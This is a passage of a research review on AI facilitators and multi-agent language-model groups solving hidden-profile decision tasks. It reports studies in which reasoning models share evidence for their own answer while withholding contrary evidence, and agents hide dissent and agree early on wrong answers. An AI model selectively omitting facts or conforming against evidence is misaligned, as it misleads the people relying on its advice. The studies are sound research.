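Hearing from everyone had limited value in this task, though, because only three of the five members held unshared facts. When one of the other two finally spoke, they could add only facts that somebody else also knew.

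The differences in the share choosing Eldoron could all be due to chance. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional facilitators. But *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes*, an older study, found a similar result with human facilitators. Facilitated groups worked together better and felt more cohesive, but their performance didn't significantly improve.

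### Why the extra facts didn't help

For the last row of the table, Alsobay and colleagues gave each city a point for every merit the group mentioned and subtracted one for every fault. By this count, 63% of the groups with an AI facilitator should have chosen Eldoron, but only 23% did. Among groups without help, 60% should have chosen it and 31% did.

So the extra facts hardly changed which city was ahead. One likely reason is that the AI encouraged people to cover the three cities more evenly, which brings out facts about Myloria and Cragnio too. Even when the mentioned facts favoured Eldoron, most groups with the AI chose another city.

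The count probably exaggerates how often groups ignored good evidence, because it leaves out facts that members knew but nobody mentioned. Suppose a group mentions one of Eldoron's unshared merits, one merit of Myloria, and Eldoron's friendly residents, which members had already read about. Eldoron leads by two points to one in the discussion. But members have learned only one new thing in its favour and, counting everything they now know, no member would have Eldoron ahead of Myloria. So some groups that seem to have failed to use the facts had not shared enough of them.

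Alsobay and colleagues also estimated how closely the facts groups mentioned tracked their final choice. Each extra point for Eldoron multiplied the odds of choosing it over Myloria by e^0.395, or 1.48. Each extra point for Myloria multiplied those odds by e^-0.734, or 0.48. Measured by the size of these exponents, a point for Myloria, the favoured wrong option, weighed 1.86 times as much as a point for Eldoron, the best one.

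A facilitator that asks for everything people know can therefore make the group less likely to choose Eldoron, the better city. Drawing out one more merit of each city multiplies the odds of choosing Eldoron by 1.48 × 0.48 = 0.71. A fault of Myloria, by contrast, multiplies those odds by 1/0.48 = 2.08, compared with 1.48 for a merit of Eldoron. A facilitator might do better to ask what is wrong with the leading option.

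That advice is speculative because the estimates are correlations. A group that already leans towards Myloria will probably mention more of its merits, in which case the preference affects which facts come up. Biased evaluation would produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Long before language models, researchers had seen groups share more information without making better decisions. Dennis (1996), in *Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making*, compared groups that talked aloud with groups that used a group support system, software for running meetings. The groups with the software exchanged about 50% more information, enough for each to identify the best option, but only one group chose it. Dennis suggests that people may have struggled to combine new facts with what they already knew, or may have given less credit to anonymous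 comments.

A follow-up, *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making* (Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor, 1997), found that groups always exchanged more information with the software, but its effect on their decisions depended on how opinion was divided. Decisions improved when a clear majority faced a minority, because the software helped the minority overcome the influence of the majority's preference. When no option had a majority, groups using the software made worse decisions and took longer.

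### A facilitator that decides when to speak

Córdova and colleagues had 138 groups of three choose a new professor from three candidates. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. Participants were told that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members of a group saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member also saw the ratings for two attributes that the others did not see. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings on each sheet.

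| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All sheets combined | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first member's own facts already favour A, the best candidate, so this isn't strictly a hidden profile. It is still demanding, because the second member has to hear about all three of A's unshared exceptional ratings before A ranks above B.

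A third of the groups had no AI. In another third, each member had a private AI facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. In the rest, one AI wrote to the whole group. Both versions decided when to speak in the same way:

1. Every ten seconds, the system checks the chat for new messages.
2. If it finds one, GPT-5 reads the conversation and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment. It can summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate against the emerging choice.
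3. The system compares the highest score with a threshold of 70. If the score is 70 or lower, the AI stays silent.
4. If the score is higher, GPT-5 follows a second set of instructions to write the message, in at most 75 words.
5. The system checks the chat again. If somebody has written in the meantime, it discards the message and starts over. Otherwise, it sends the message.

The scoring instructions list cues for each intervention. A summary scores higher when people discuss several topics at once or repeat themselves. A nudge scores higher when someone hasn't spoken for eight to ten lines, or has talked about the candidates without naming an attribute. An objection scores higher when all three members agree quickly and nobody has raised a doubt. Scores should be low at the start of the discussion and soon after a similar intervention. The instructions describe 60 to 70 as a moderate need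 and 80 to 100 as a strong one, so the threshold should let through only interventions the model scores as strongly needed.

Suppose Ruth and Omar are comparing merits while Joan has written only that B looks good to her. The model might score a summary at 45, a nudge at 85 and an objection at 30. The system then has the AI nudge Joan, perhaps by asking what she has read about the options. If she mentions one of A's merits before the message is ready, the message never appears.

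The AI also had an advantage that a facilitator in an ordinary meeting would lack. Its instructions left out the ratings but listed the attributes that each member alone had read about. The version that wrote to the whole group could therefore ask the right member about teaching, for instance, though it could not reveal that nobody else had this information. The private version had such a list only for the person it was helping.

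### What changed in the conversations

Without an AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A. With either version of the AI, 26 of 46 did (56.5%).

The two versions seem to have affected the discussion differently. Unaided groups mentioned 1.7 unshared facts about A on average. Groups with a common AI mentioned 2.3, a reliable increase, perhaps because it had information about what all three members could contribute. Groups with private AIs mentioned 1.9, but the difference from unaided groups could be due to chance. However, groups with private AIs repeated shared facts only about half as often as unaided groups that covered as many facts in as many messages. The common AI's effect on repetition was smaller and less certain.

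Since the success rates were identical, neither more unshared facts nor less repetition is a good explanation for both. With both versions, group members expressed more agreement. For a given number of messages, nearly 60% more endorsed a candidate someone had proposed.

This is a surprising effect for a facilitator that objects when people agree too fast. Its objections reached 56% of participants in the private version and 76% in the common one. But almost everyone received a summary, and the summaries may have mattered more. The AI's instructions were to list how many exceptional ratings people had mentioned for each candidate. The right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, so once members had shared the facts, the summary showed them which candidate to choose.

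Córdova and colleagues didn't test the three interventions separately, so this remains a guess. They suggest another mechanism for the private version: when an AI repeats a colleague's fact, the fact may seem better confirmed.

### Discovery or unanimity

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, the best candidate. Members also had a financial reason to agree, because each earned a $1.50 bonus only if the vote for A was unanimous. The AI may therefore have helped by persuading the one dissenter in groups where the other two members already favored A.

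Córdova and colleagues report how much the AI raised the odds of a unanimous vote, and I derived the second row below from that figure. The last two rows come from their appendix. For each group, they worked out how many members could tell that A was best from their own sheets and what had come up in the discussion.

| | No AI | Private AIs | Common AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
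| Unanimous for any candidate | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Unanimous for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for A when at most one member could tell | 6 of 28 (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Unanimous for A when two or three could tell | 9 of 18 (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

Unanimous groups were right about equally often in all three conditions (65% without an AI, 70% with private AIs and 68% with a common one). If they had been right 65% of the time in every condition, the rise in unanimity alone would still have produced about 20 points of the 24-percentage-point gain.

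With the AI, 14 or 15 more groups were unanimous, and 11 more were unanimously right. That is more than chance would produce, since groups that chose a candidate at random would have been right a third of the time. However, many of the extra unanimous groups might have had two votes for A even without the AI, and the published results don't include those votes. If half of the split groups in every condition had two votes for A, counting majority decisions as well as unanimous ones would reduce the AI's benefit from 24 points to 8 or 9.

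Surfacing unshared information explains very little of the benefit. In 23 groups with a common AI, at least two members could tell that A was best, compared with 18 groups without an AI and only 13 with private AIs. Yet the groups with private AIs did just as well as those with a common one. If the groups with an AI had voted for A only as often as unaided groups with the same number of informed members, 32% would have succeeded with private AIs and 36% with a common one. Better-informed members account for at most about 3 of the 24 percentage points gained.

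The rest of the benefit came from what groups did with a given amount of information, and some of it looks like better use of that information. When at least two members could tell that A was best, unaided groups voted unanimously for A only half the time, while groups with an AI did so in 27 of 36 cases. With so few groups, this difference, taken alone, could be due to chance.

But 25 of the 52 successes with an AI came from groups where at most one member had enough facts to prefer A. This could happen in at least two ways. Someone could say that A has three exceptional ratings without naming them. No facts would be counted as mentioned in the appendix, but the others would have learned something useful. Or the others could have deferred to the member whose sheet favoured A from the start. An AI that encourages this kind of deference would do harm in a group where the most persuasive member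 is wrong.

### Why the experiments disagree

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | Three different candidates, one of them right |
| Basis for choosing | Reasonable criteria | Most exceptional ratings |
| Pay | Flat | Bonus for a unanimous correct vote |
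| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing | Every 90 seconds | When a score passed 70 |
| AI objected to early agreement | No | Yes |
| AI knew who had read what | No | Yes, but not the ratings |
| Counted as success | Majority for the best option | Unanimity for the best option |

The best evidence comes from a study of how members' initial preferences affect a group's decision. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had groups of three choose an airline pilot, with the facts divided as they later were in the experiment with Alex. They asked people for their preferences first and formed the groups based on the answers. When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups found the best one. The figure was 26% when members disagreed but none preferred the best candidate, and 62% when one member preferred the best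 candidate.

The groups choosing a city resemble those that succeeded 7% of the time, and the groups choosing a professor resemble those that succeeded 62% of the time. *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) describes an even closer match, an experiment in which three people chose among three candidates for a professorship. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report that half of the groups with three different favourites found the best candidate, and none of the groups that started in agreement did.

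A facilitator plausibly has an easier job when one member is already arguing for A. It only has to keep the group discussing that argument long enough for the others to weigh it. When everyone starts out preferring Myloria, somebody first has to think of arguing for Eldoron.

This explanation has two difficulties. First, unaided groups did about equally well in the two experiments (31% and 33%), although having a supporter of the right answer should have given groups in the second a large advantage. The stricter standard of success may hide some of that advantage, and the chats were short, with a median of under eight minutes. Second, Dennis and colleagues reported that their software made decisions worse when no option had a majority, and the groups choosing a professor were set up to start without one.

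A stated rule could also help. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students discussed a murder mystery in which the critical clues were unshared. The culprit was identified by 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to do so, and by 35% of the groups that believed the evidence was insufficient. Córdova and colleagues gave people similar confidence that they could find the answer, along with a formula, and checked that everyone understood it. In the other experiment, people were free to care more about Myloria's nightlife than about Eldoron's public transport.

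The rule can't be the whole explanation, because the unaided groups choosing a professor had the same rule. In 15 of those groups, every member could tell that A was best, but only nine of the 15 voted unanimously for A. A rule may still make a facilitator more useful. Both AIs kept some kind of score, and members can use a score to settle an argument only if they have all accepted that the option with the highest score wins.

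Group size probably affects what a facilitator spends its time on. In groups of three, people already took part fairly equally, and only 22% of those with a private AI received a nudge. In groups of five, at least one person usually contributed no facts unless the AI stepped in. That AI had about seven messages to draw out five people, keep a tally and leave time for a decision.

Its messages were also long, averaging 79 words. Seven of them come to about 550 words, or more than two minutes of reading in a ten-minute discussion. Participants complained of repetition and of feeling rushed. GPT-5's messages weren't necessarily much shorter, but it was supposed to send them only when needed. Neither team compared a fixed schedule with a flexible one, so we don't know how much the timing mattered.

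The evidence for the other differences is weaker. GPT-5 is the more capable model, but the human facilitators in the first experiment didn't improve decisions either, so a more capable facilitator may not be enough. Objections seem well suited to a group that agrees on the wrong city. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which devil's advocates improved decisions, though real disagreement seems to help more. In the professor experiment, more people received objections in the common version than in the private one, but the common version didn't produce more correct votes.

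The most straightforward difference between the studies is how often group members agreed. Alsobay and colleagues asked each member to report the group's decision, and in 254 of 281 groups all the reports matched. In the unaided groups choosing a professor, only half of the votes were unanimous. An AI that works mainly by bringing people into agreement would have had almost nothing to add in Alsobay and colleagues' groups.

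### Changes that would identify the cause

Separating these explanations requires changing one feature at a time. The easiest check, which needs no new participants, is for Córdova and colleagues to recount their votes by majority. This would show how much of the benefit remains when one dissenter can no longer turn a success into a failure.

| Change | If the benefit disappears, it depended on |
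|---|---|
| Professor task: every sheet favours the same wrong candidate | Someone supporting the right candidate from the start |
| Professor task: no rule about exceptional ratings | An agreed way to settle the choice |
| Professor task: summaries without counts | The AI doing the arithmetic |
| Professor task: no objections | The devil's advocate |
| Professor task: messages every 90 seconds | Choosing the moment to speak |
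| Professor task: no list of who has read what | Knowing whom to ask |
| Professor task: five members | Small groups |
| Professor task: GPT-4o in place of GPT-5 | The model |

The first change in the table, which Córdova and colleagues also propose, is the most important. Groups need the most help when everyone arrives with the same wrong preference, and they haven't yet tested their facilitator on such groups. Removing the counts from the summaries should come next. If the benefit then disappears, the AI was helping by doing the arithmetic for a task with a known formula, and few hiring committees have such a formula.

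Researchers could also do the reverse and try to produce a benefit in the city task. Alsobay and colleagues have released their transcripts and experimental software, so another team could tell participants that the right answer is the city whose merits most outnumber its faults, and change nothing else. If facilitated groups then did better than unaided ones, the original AI had been drawing out useful facts, but the groups had lacked an agreed way to use them.

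## Do language models neglect unshared facts themselves?

An AI advisor that mostly repeats what everyone has already said adds support for the favoured wrong option. The same habit would also matter among the models within an advisor, because developers increasingly build AI systems as teams of models that each see different material and then confer. To find out whether language models neglect unshared facts, researchers have given hidden profiles to groups made up only of language models.

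### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for groups of three or four models. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They have all read that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels, that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also has one unshared fact:

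- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire has blocked the truck.

Together, the four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill, though none of them looks decisive alone. Ruth, Omar and Joan have an easier task, because each of their unshared facts plainly favors A.

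Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks by hand and adapted five from experiments with people. For the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidates and then attempted them without discussion. The researchers kept the 57 that it got right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one member's facts. If a group whose members are as capable as GPT-4.1 fails one of these tasks, the difficulty of the puzzle therefore doesn't explain the failure.

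The main score is the share of agents in a group that choose the right option after the discussion. Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had every fact. Nearly all the tasks have three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

The researchers also gave the three handwritten tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted online for 15 minutes and earned up to $2 each for correct answers.

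| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (3 tasks) | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 (same 3 tasks) | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (65 tasks) | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

The comparison shows that GPT-4.1 has much the same problem as people. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. With so few groups, the difference between 38.5% and 23.3% could be due to chance, so these results don't show that GPT-4.1 pools facts worse than people do.

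Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score of the 15 models. Otherwise, stronger models were not reliably better at pooling information. The GPT-5 models did little or no better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and discussion made no difference for GPT-5 Nano.

### Newer models

The models in that comparison date from 2025, but later ones have the same weakness. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HiddenBench. The model chose correctly 95.4% of the time when it had all the facts, but groups that took turns to speak did so only 43.1% of the time. Their results for Alibaba's Qwen3 family also show that individual ability helps little. Between the versions with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters, accuracy with all the facts rose from 26.7% to 82.6%, while accuracy after discussion rose only from 9.2% to 28.2%.

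There are few results for the newest proprietary models. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave several models a hidden profile. Every GPT-5.5 agent voted for the best candidate, and no Claude 4.6 Sonnet agent did. This contrast is weak evidence about which model is better, because all the accuracy scores on this task are multiples of one third, as they would be if each came from a single group of three. When the researchers limited messages and gave the agents advice from theories of collaboration, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell to zero. Some agents had taken the advice as a reason to be polite and agree early.

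The newest models in these group tests date from mid-2026 and include GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. As of early December 2026, no comparable results appear to have been published for the leading companies' current flagship models. It is therefore unknown whether those models still neglect unshared facts in a group. They may well do better, since some recent flagships were good at drawing a fact out of a scripted teammate.

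### Unstated, unasked for, or cut off by agreement

To locate the failure, Li and colleagues changed the discussion procedure on 18 of the tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, for two rounds | 80.0% | 72.7% |
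| Each agent states everything it has at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models nearly always chose correctly once all the facts were out. Their problem is therefore mainly one of surfacing. People choosing a host city, by contrast, often chose wrongly even when the facts they had mentioned favoured the best option. (The size of the gains in the table may not be typical. On the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% in ordinary discussion, so either these 18 tasks were unusually hard or something else in the set-up differed.)

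In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) searched the transcripts of two-round discussions between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents and found that only 1.7% of the unshared facts appeared in full. The sampling model described earlier would predict far more. A HiddenBench agent has about four shared facts and one unshared fact, so if it stated one at random in each of its two turns, it would state the unshared fact with probability 1 - 0.8^2, or 36%.

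The 1.7% is probably too low, because the search matched text and could miss a fact that an agent had reworded. But a second result also suggests that the agents left facts out of their discussions. Another copy of the model, which had been given none of the facts, chose correctly 25.6% of the time after reading a full transcript, 35.9% after reading no discussion, and 89.7% after reading a list of all the facts.

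Part of the reason is that HiddenBench's instructions limit each message to one or two sentences and don't mention that other agents have different information. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents about the difference, their score on the three handwritten tasks rose from 23.3% to 36.7%. An instruction to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well short of the 73.3% they reached with full information.

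Agents also choose which facts to share. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a hiring task in which every finding counts equally. In the hardest version, all five agents read the same three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has private notes with one more finding for the weaker candidate and two more for the stronger. Each agent therefore has four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. In every round, an agent can show the others one of its private notes.

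If each agent shows the note that supports its current choice, everyone counts 8 to 3 for the weaker candidate, and the discussion has made matters worse. If each agent instead shows a note that contradicts its choice, everyone counts 7 to 4 for the stronger candidate.

Models that reason before answering tended towards the harmful pattern of sharing evidence for their own answer and withholding contrary evidence. The older GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason first, more often shared enough evidence. It used that evidence less well but still gained more from discussion. This may help explain why stronger models aren't reliably better in groups. A model that builds a good case for its first choice may also be better at identifying which facts to leave out.

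Failing to ask matters most when the holder of a fact can't tell that anyone needs it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) isolated this effect with a lookup task in which one agent has a repair manual and another knows which error code has come up. Messages were limited to 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two Qwen3.5 models were right in all 100 cases when the agent with the code stated it first, but in only 74 when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code. Stating the code first gave no advantage when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit into one message.

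Being asked therefore matters most when an advisor has too many facts to list. Asking isn't automatic either, since Google's small Gemma 4 model left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

The same researchers show why exchanging opinions cannot replace exchanging facts. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. They learn nothing by exchanging those estimates, but they would learn whether the order matches by exchanging the connector types.

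Finally, groups of models can agree before they have shared their facts. Li and colleagues saw this in the weaker models, whereas the best ones pointed out when information was new to them and requested more. Longer discussion didn't solve the problem, as GPT-4.1 groups improved up to 15 rounds but did worse at 20 than at 15.

Mansuri and colleagues describe the process with a simple model. An agent that disagrees with the visible majority goes along with it with probability c, and if it does, it also adopts the majority's answer in private with probability a. An agent that speaks up may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this corrects wrong answers. Starting from a very small minority with the right answer, that minority grows if

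(1 - c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the group can recover only if fewer than about 55% of dissenters hide their view. Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often than other models, but they adopted the majority's answer so readily that their limit for recovery was lower still. Turning reasoning off increased the benefit of discussion.

The evidence therefore suggests that the main problem is agents not stating their unshared facts. Early agreement makes this worse because it leaves them no reason to do so. Failing to ask for these facts matters less in tasks this small, where each agent could state its one unshared fact in a sentence.

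### Deciding when to go on talking

Babu and colleagues designed Consilience, a system that manages the discussion from outside. It has none of the agents' private facts and doesn't answer the question itself, which makes it similar to a facilitator. After each message, it goes through these steps:

1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The system scores the state of the discussion: how unsure the group is, how much the agents disagree, whether the last message repeated old information or added evidence, how long the discussion has run, and whether the group is agreeing too early.
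3. It picks an action. It can have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact, or it can bring in an agent that has said little.
4. It picks the speaker. Challenges and explanations go to the agent whose view differs most from the average, and requests for facts go to the one that has spoken least.

The score for early agreement is p(1 - g), where p is the group's average belief in the leading answer and g is a rating, from 0 to 1, of the new evidence in the last message. It applies only near the start of a discussion, when p is above 0.7 and g is below 0.3. Suppose a group's average belief in option B is 0.8 after three messages. If the last message is rated 0.1 for new evidence, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The group looks confident without having learned much, so the system calls for a challenge. The simplest version of the system follows fixed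 rules. It allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if one answer is well ahead, disagreement is low and the score is zero.

This version chose correctly in 83% of cases on average across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. Its accuracy was 13 points higher than that of single agents that had all the facts. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it chose correctly every time.

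Consilience also has a statistical guarantee. Before it acts, the system simulates what would happen after each possible action, and the guarantee limits how much worse the chosen action can be than the best alternative, judged by the system's own score. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the final answer is right. Nobody could run such simulations on a real meeting, but the method doesn't seem to need them, since the rule-based version still averaged about 82% on the same 12 models without them.

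Choosing when to stop also seems to matter less than choosing whom to ask. When a language model directed the discussion, its average score on HiddenBench was 80% whether or not it could call the vote, though this ability helped on a second set of tasks. Removing the action that brings in quiet agents hurt performance most, followed by removing the request for new facts.

Those requests also complicate the comparison with ordinary discussion. When Consilience asks an agent for an unshared, relevant fact, it also reveals that such facts exist and should be shared. Agents speaking in a fixed order are never told this. With two fixed rounds of facts and doubts and no controller, Li and colleagues reached 73% to 80% on their 18 tasks. Much of the gain may come from asking for facts, and less from judging when to ask.

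### Model groups agree more than people do

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared groups of models with 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason selection task. In this puzzle, people see four cards and must decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other." The answer is the vowel and the odd number, but most people get it wrong.

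For each participant, Shao created an agent that started with that person's pre-discussion answer. The agents then held their own discussion, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in either chat or reasoning mode. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% reached full agreement. The matching agent groups did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this subset after seeing the data, but the planned comparison of all 100 groups showed a larger gap. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, whereas almost every agent did.

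Agreement did not indicate accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the model couldn't rely on the well-known solution, 98.7% of the reasoning groups still agreed, but in 74.0% of all cases they agreed on a wrong answer.

In chat mode, groups agreed much more often when the agents could read one another's messages. On the original puzzle, the share of groups that ended in agreement rose from 31% to 87%, and agreement on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% to 32%. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed even without any contact, presumably because each agent solved the familiar puzzle independently.

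All members of a Wason group see the same cards, so the study has no unshared facts and is evidence only about the tendency to agree. Whether agents or people agree more readily may also depend on the task. In a small comparison with five groups of students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, a topic with no correct answer, the agents held on to their opinions more than the students did.

### One advisor among people

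A group of models can score low even when each member usually states its unshared facts, because most HiddenBench tasks require all of them. If each agent stated its own with probability 0.8, a group of four would bring out every fact 41% of the time (0.8^4), and a group of seven 21% of the time. Actual scores fell faster, from 32.1% for groups of four to 2.3% for groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks. A single advisor has to state only its own facts, and the people in its group may ask questions that copies of the same model wouldn't. The person who sets up the advisor can also tell it which facts nobody else has.

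Selective sharing is more likely to carry over to AI advisors, because it depends on the advisor's own preference. A partly informed AI in Joan's place will probably favour B. If it shares only what supports its choice, it will repeat the merits of B that Ruth and Omar have already read and omit the two facts they lack, which helps them no more than saying nothing. Instructing the AI to list every fact before it recommends anything should reduce this risk, and procedures for mixed groups build on the same idea.

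A fully informed advisor avoids most of these problems, since models usually choose well when they have all the facts. But it can still give too much weight to what many people have said. Imel and colleagues gave models complete lists of facts in which the unshared facts favoured the right option and the shared ones favoured a wrong option. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 97.2% of the time when the facts were unlabelled, but only 72.8% when each fact had a label showing which agents had stated it.

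This resembles social validation in people, and it could affect any assistant that takes minutes and then gives advice. Deleting the names doesn't always help. In the same experiments, removing the labels made one model less accurate when the widely known facts were the useful ones. Agreement is also evidence if, for example, three people checked a reference separately and heard the same thing. The assistant therefore needs information on whether people found something out independently or all read it on the same sheet.

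## Does an AI voice displace what people would have said?

An AI advisor that adds facts can still reduce the total number a group discusses if people respond by saying less. The AI's messages take up time, and people may assume that it has covered everything important or feel that nobody needs their contribution.

The sampling model shows how large this loss would have to be. Ruth, Omar and Joan each have a 0.4 probability of mentioning any fact they know, so on average 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 of A's merits come up. Suppose an AI that has read k of the six merits joins them and always states those k, but its presence lowers the three people's probability to q. The group then hears k + (6 - k)q merits on average.

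If the AI knows two of the merits, the group is worse off only when q falls below 0.1, at which point people have almost stopped sharing facts. If it knows one, the threshold is 0.28. If it knows none, as with a facilitator, any drop in q leaves the group worse off. Displacement is therefore most dangerous when the AI has little to add.

### The most talkative member of the team

Nixon, Choi and colleagues studied such an AI in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). Undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, had about 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded in a storm. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI in the role of a peer. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025.

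According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the AI talked more than either student in all 16 groups, but its messages contained the least new information. The students in those groups also responded less to each other.

| | Two students and an AI | Three students |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity (how much a student picks up on others' messages) | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact (how much others pick up on the student's messages) | 0.068 | 0.099 |
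| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The first two scores were about a third lower with the AI. The difference in belonging was only borderline significant. Students with an AI teammate also felt more strongly that influence in the group was unequal, and this result was clearer.

The researchers measured new information with Group Communication Analysis, a method that represents the meaning of each message as a list of numbers and compares it with earlier messages. A message scores high on "newness" if little of its meaning has already come up in the chat. The method averages each participant's scores, so an AI that writes a lot can have the lowest average and still add a fair amount of new information in total. The AI's average may also be low partly because it wrote so much, since it is hard to keep saying something new about one climber.

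Newness in this sense has little to do with whether a fact is unshared. If Ruth is the first to mention a merit of B, her message counts as new even though Omar and Joan have also read about that merit. The rescue decision wasn't a hidden profile and had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI kept useful facts from being mentioned.

It may be better evidence of whether people use the facts they hear. With an AI in the group, the students' own messages were not significantly less new or less dense in meaning, but the extent to which they took up each other's points changed. In a hidden profile, Joan might mention a merit of A and the others might not respond to it.

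SmarterArticles also reports that each student participated less with the AI, but this may only reflect how participation was scored. Group Communication Analysis normally scores it as a share of the conversation. If Nixon and colleagues used that score, an AI that writes more than a third of the messages would leave the two students with less than a third each on average, even if they wrote as much as they would have without it.

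The biggest problem with the comparison is that the groups with an AI had two people instead of three, which may change how people interact whether or not an AI is present. The researchers found no sign that the gap between the groups grew during the discussion and concluded that the social harm was immediate, but an effect of group size would also be present from the first message.

In the study reported in "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate", students felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation (a correlation of -.52). With 16 groups, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about -.8. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked. The direction of cause is therefore uncertain, and the AI may have taken a larger share in groups where the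 students had little to say to each other.

### People talk about what the AI has just mentioned

An AI can also influence what people say without reducing how much they say. Riedl and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to be either warm or formal, which changed the words it used. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version the participant had used.

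On average, each of the participants' utterances contained 3.00 words that their own chatbot had used and 2.79 that the other version had used. The complaints themselves would lead everyone to use many of the same words, so the difference between the two figures is the influence of the chatbot's style. The effect is small, about one extra word in every five utterances, but it appeared after the chatbot was gone.

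The second experiment, the voice assistant puzzle study mentioned earlier, is more relevant to groups. Twenty teams had 40 minutes to work out which rules made a treasure chest cursed. At fixed intervals, the assistant played a recorded hint, which was useful for half of the teams and misleading or irrelevant for the others. Riedl and colleagues tracked how often each team talked about particular parts of the puzzle.

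Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned than at other times, even though 77% of people did not see the assistant as a member of the team.

For a hidden profile, the effect could help or hinder the group. If the AI mentions a merit of A that only Joan has read about, the others may ask about A and bring out more of its merits. If it repeats the merits of B, it directs attention to facts everybody already has. An AI summary of the discussion could do this by accident, because most of what people say early on is shared. These are inferences from the puzzle, since Riedl and colleagues did not count unshared facts. Every team also had an assistant, so the study can't show whether teams would have covered more of the puzzle without one.

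The assistant's voice may have mattered too. Among the teams that got poor hints, those whose assistant had a robotic voice often said "we", while those whose assistant sounded human rarely did. The researchers interpret the frequent "we" as people uniting against an outsider. There were only five teams of each kind, so this is weak evidence that an AI that resembles a colleague disrupts a group more.

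### When people don't know that a teammate is an AI

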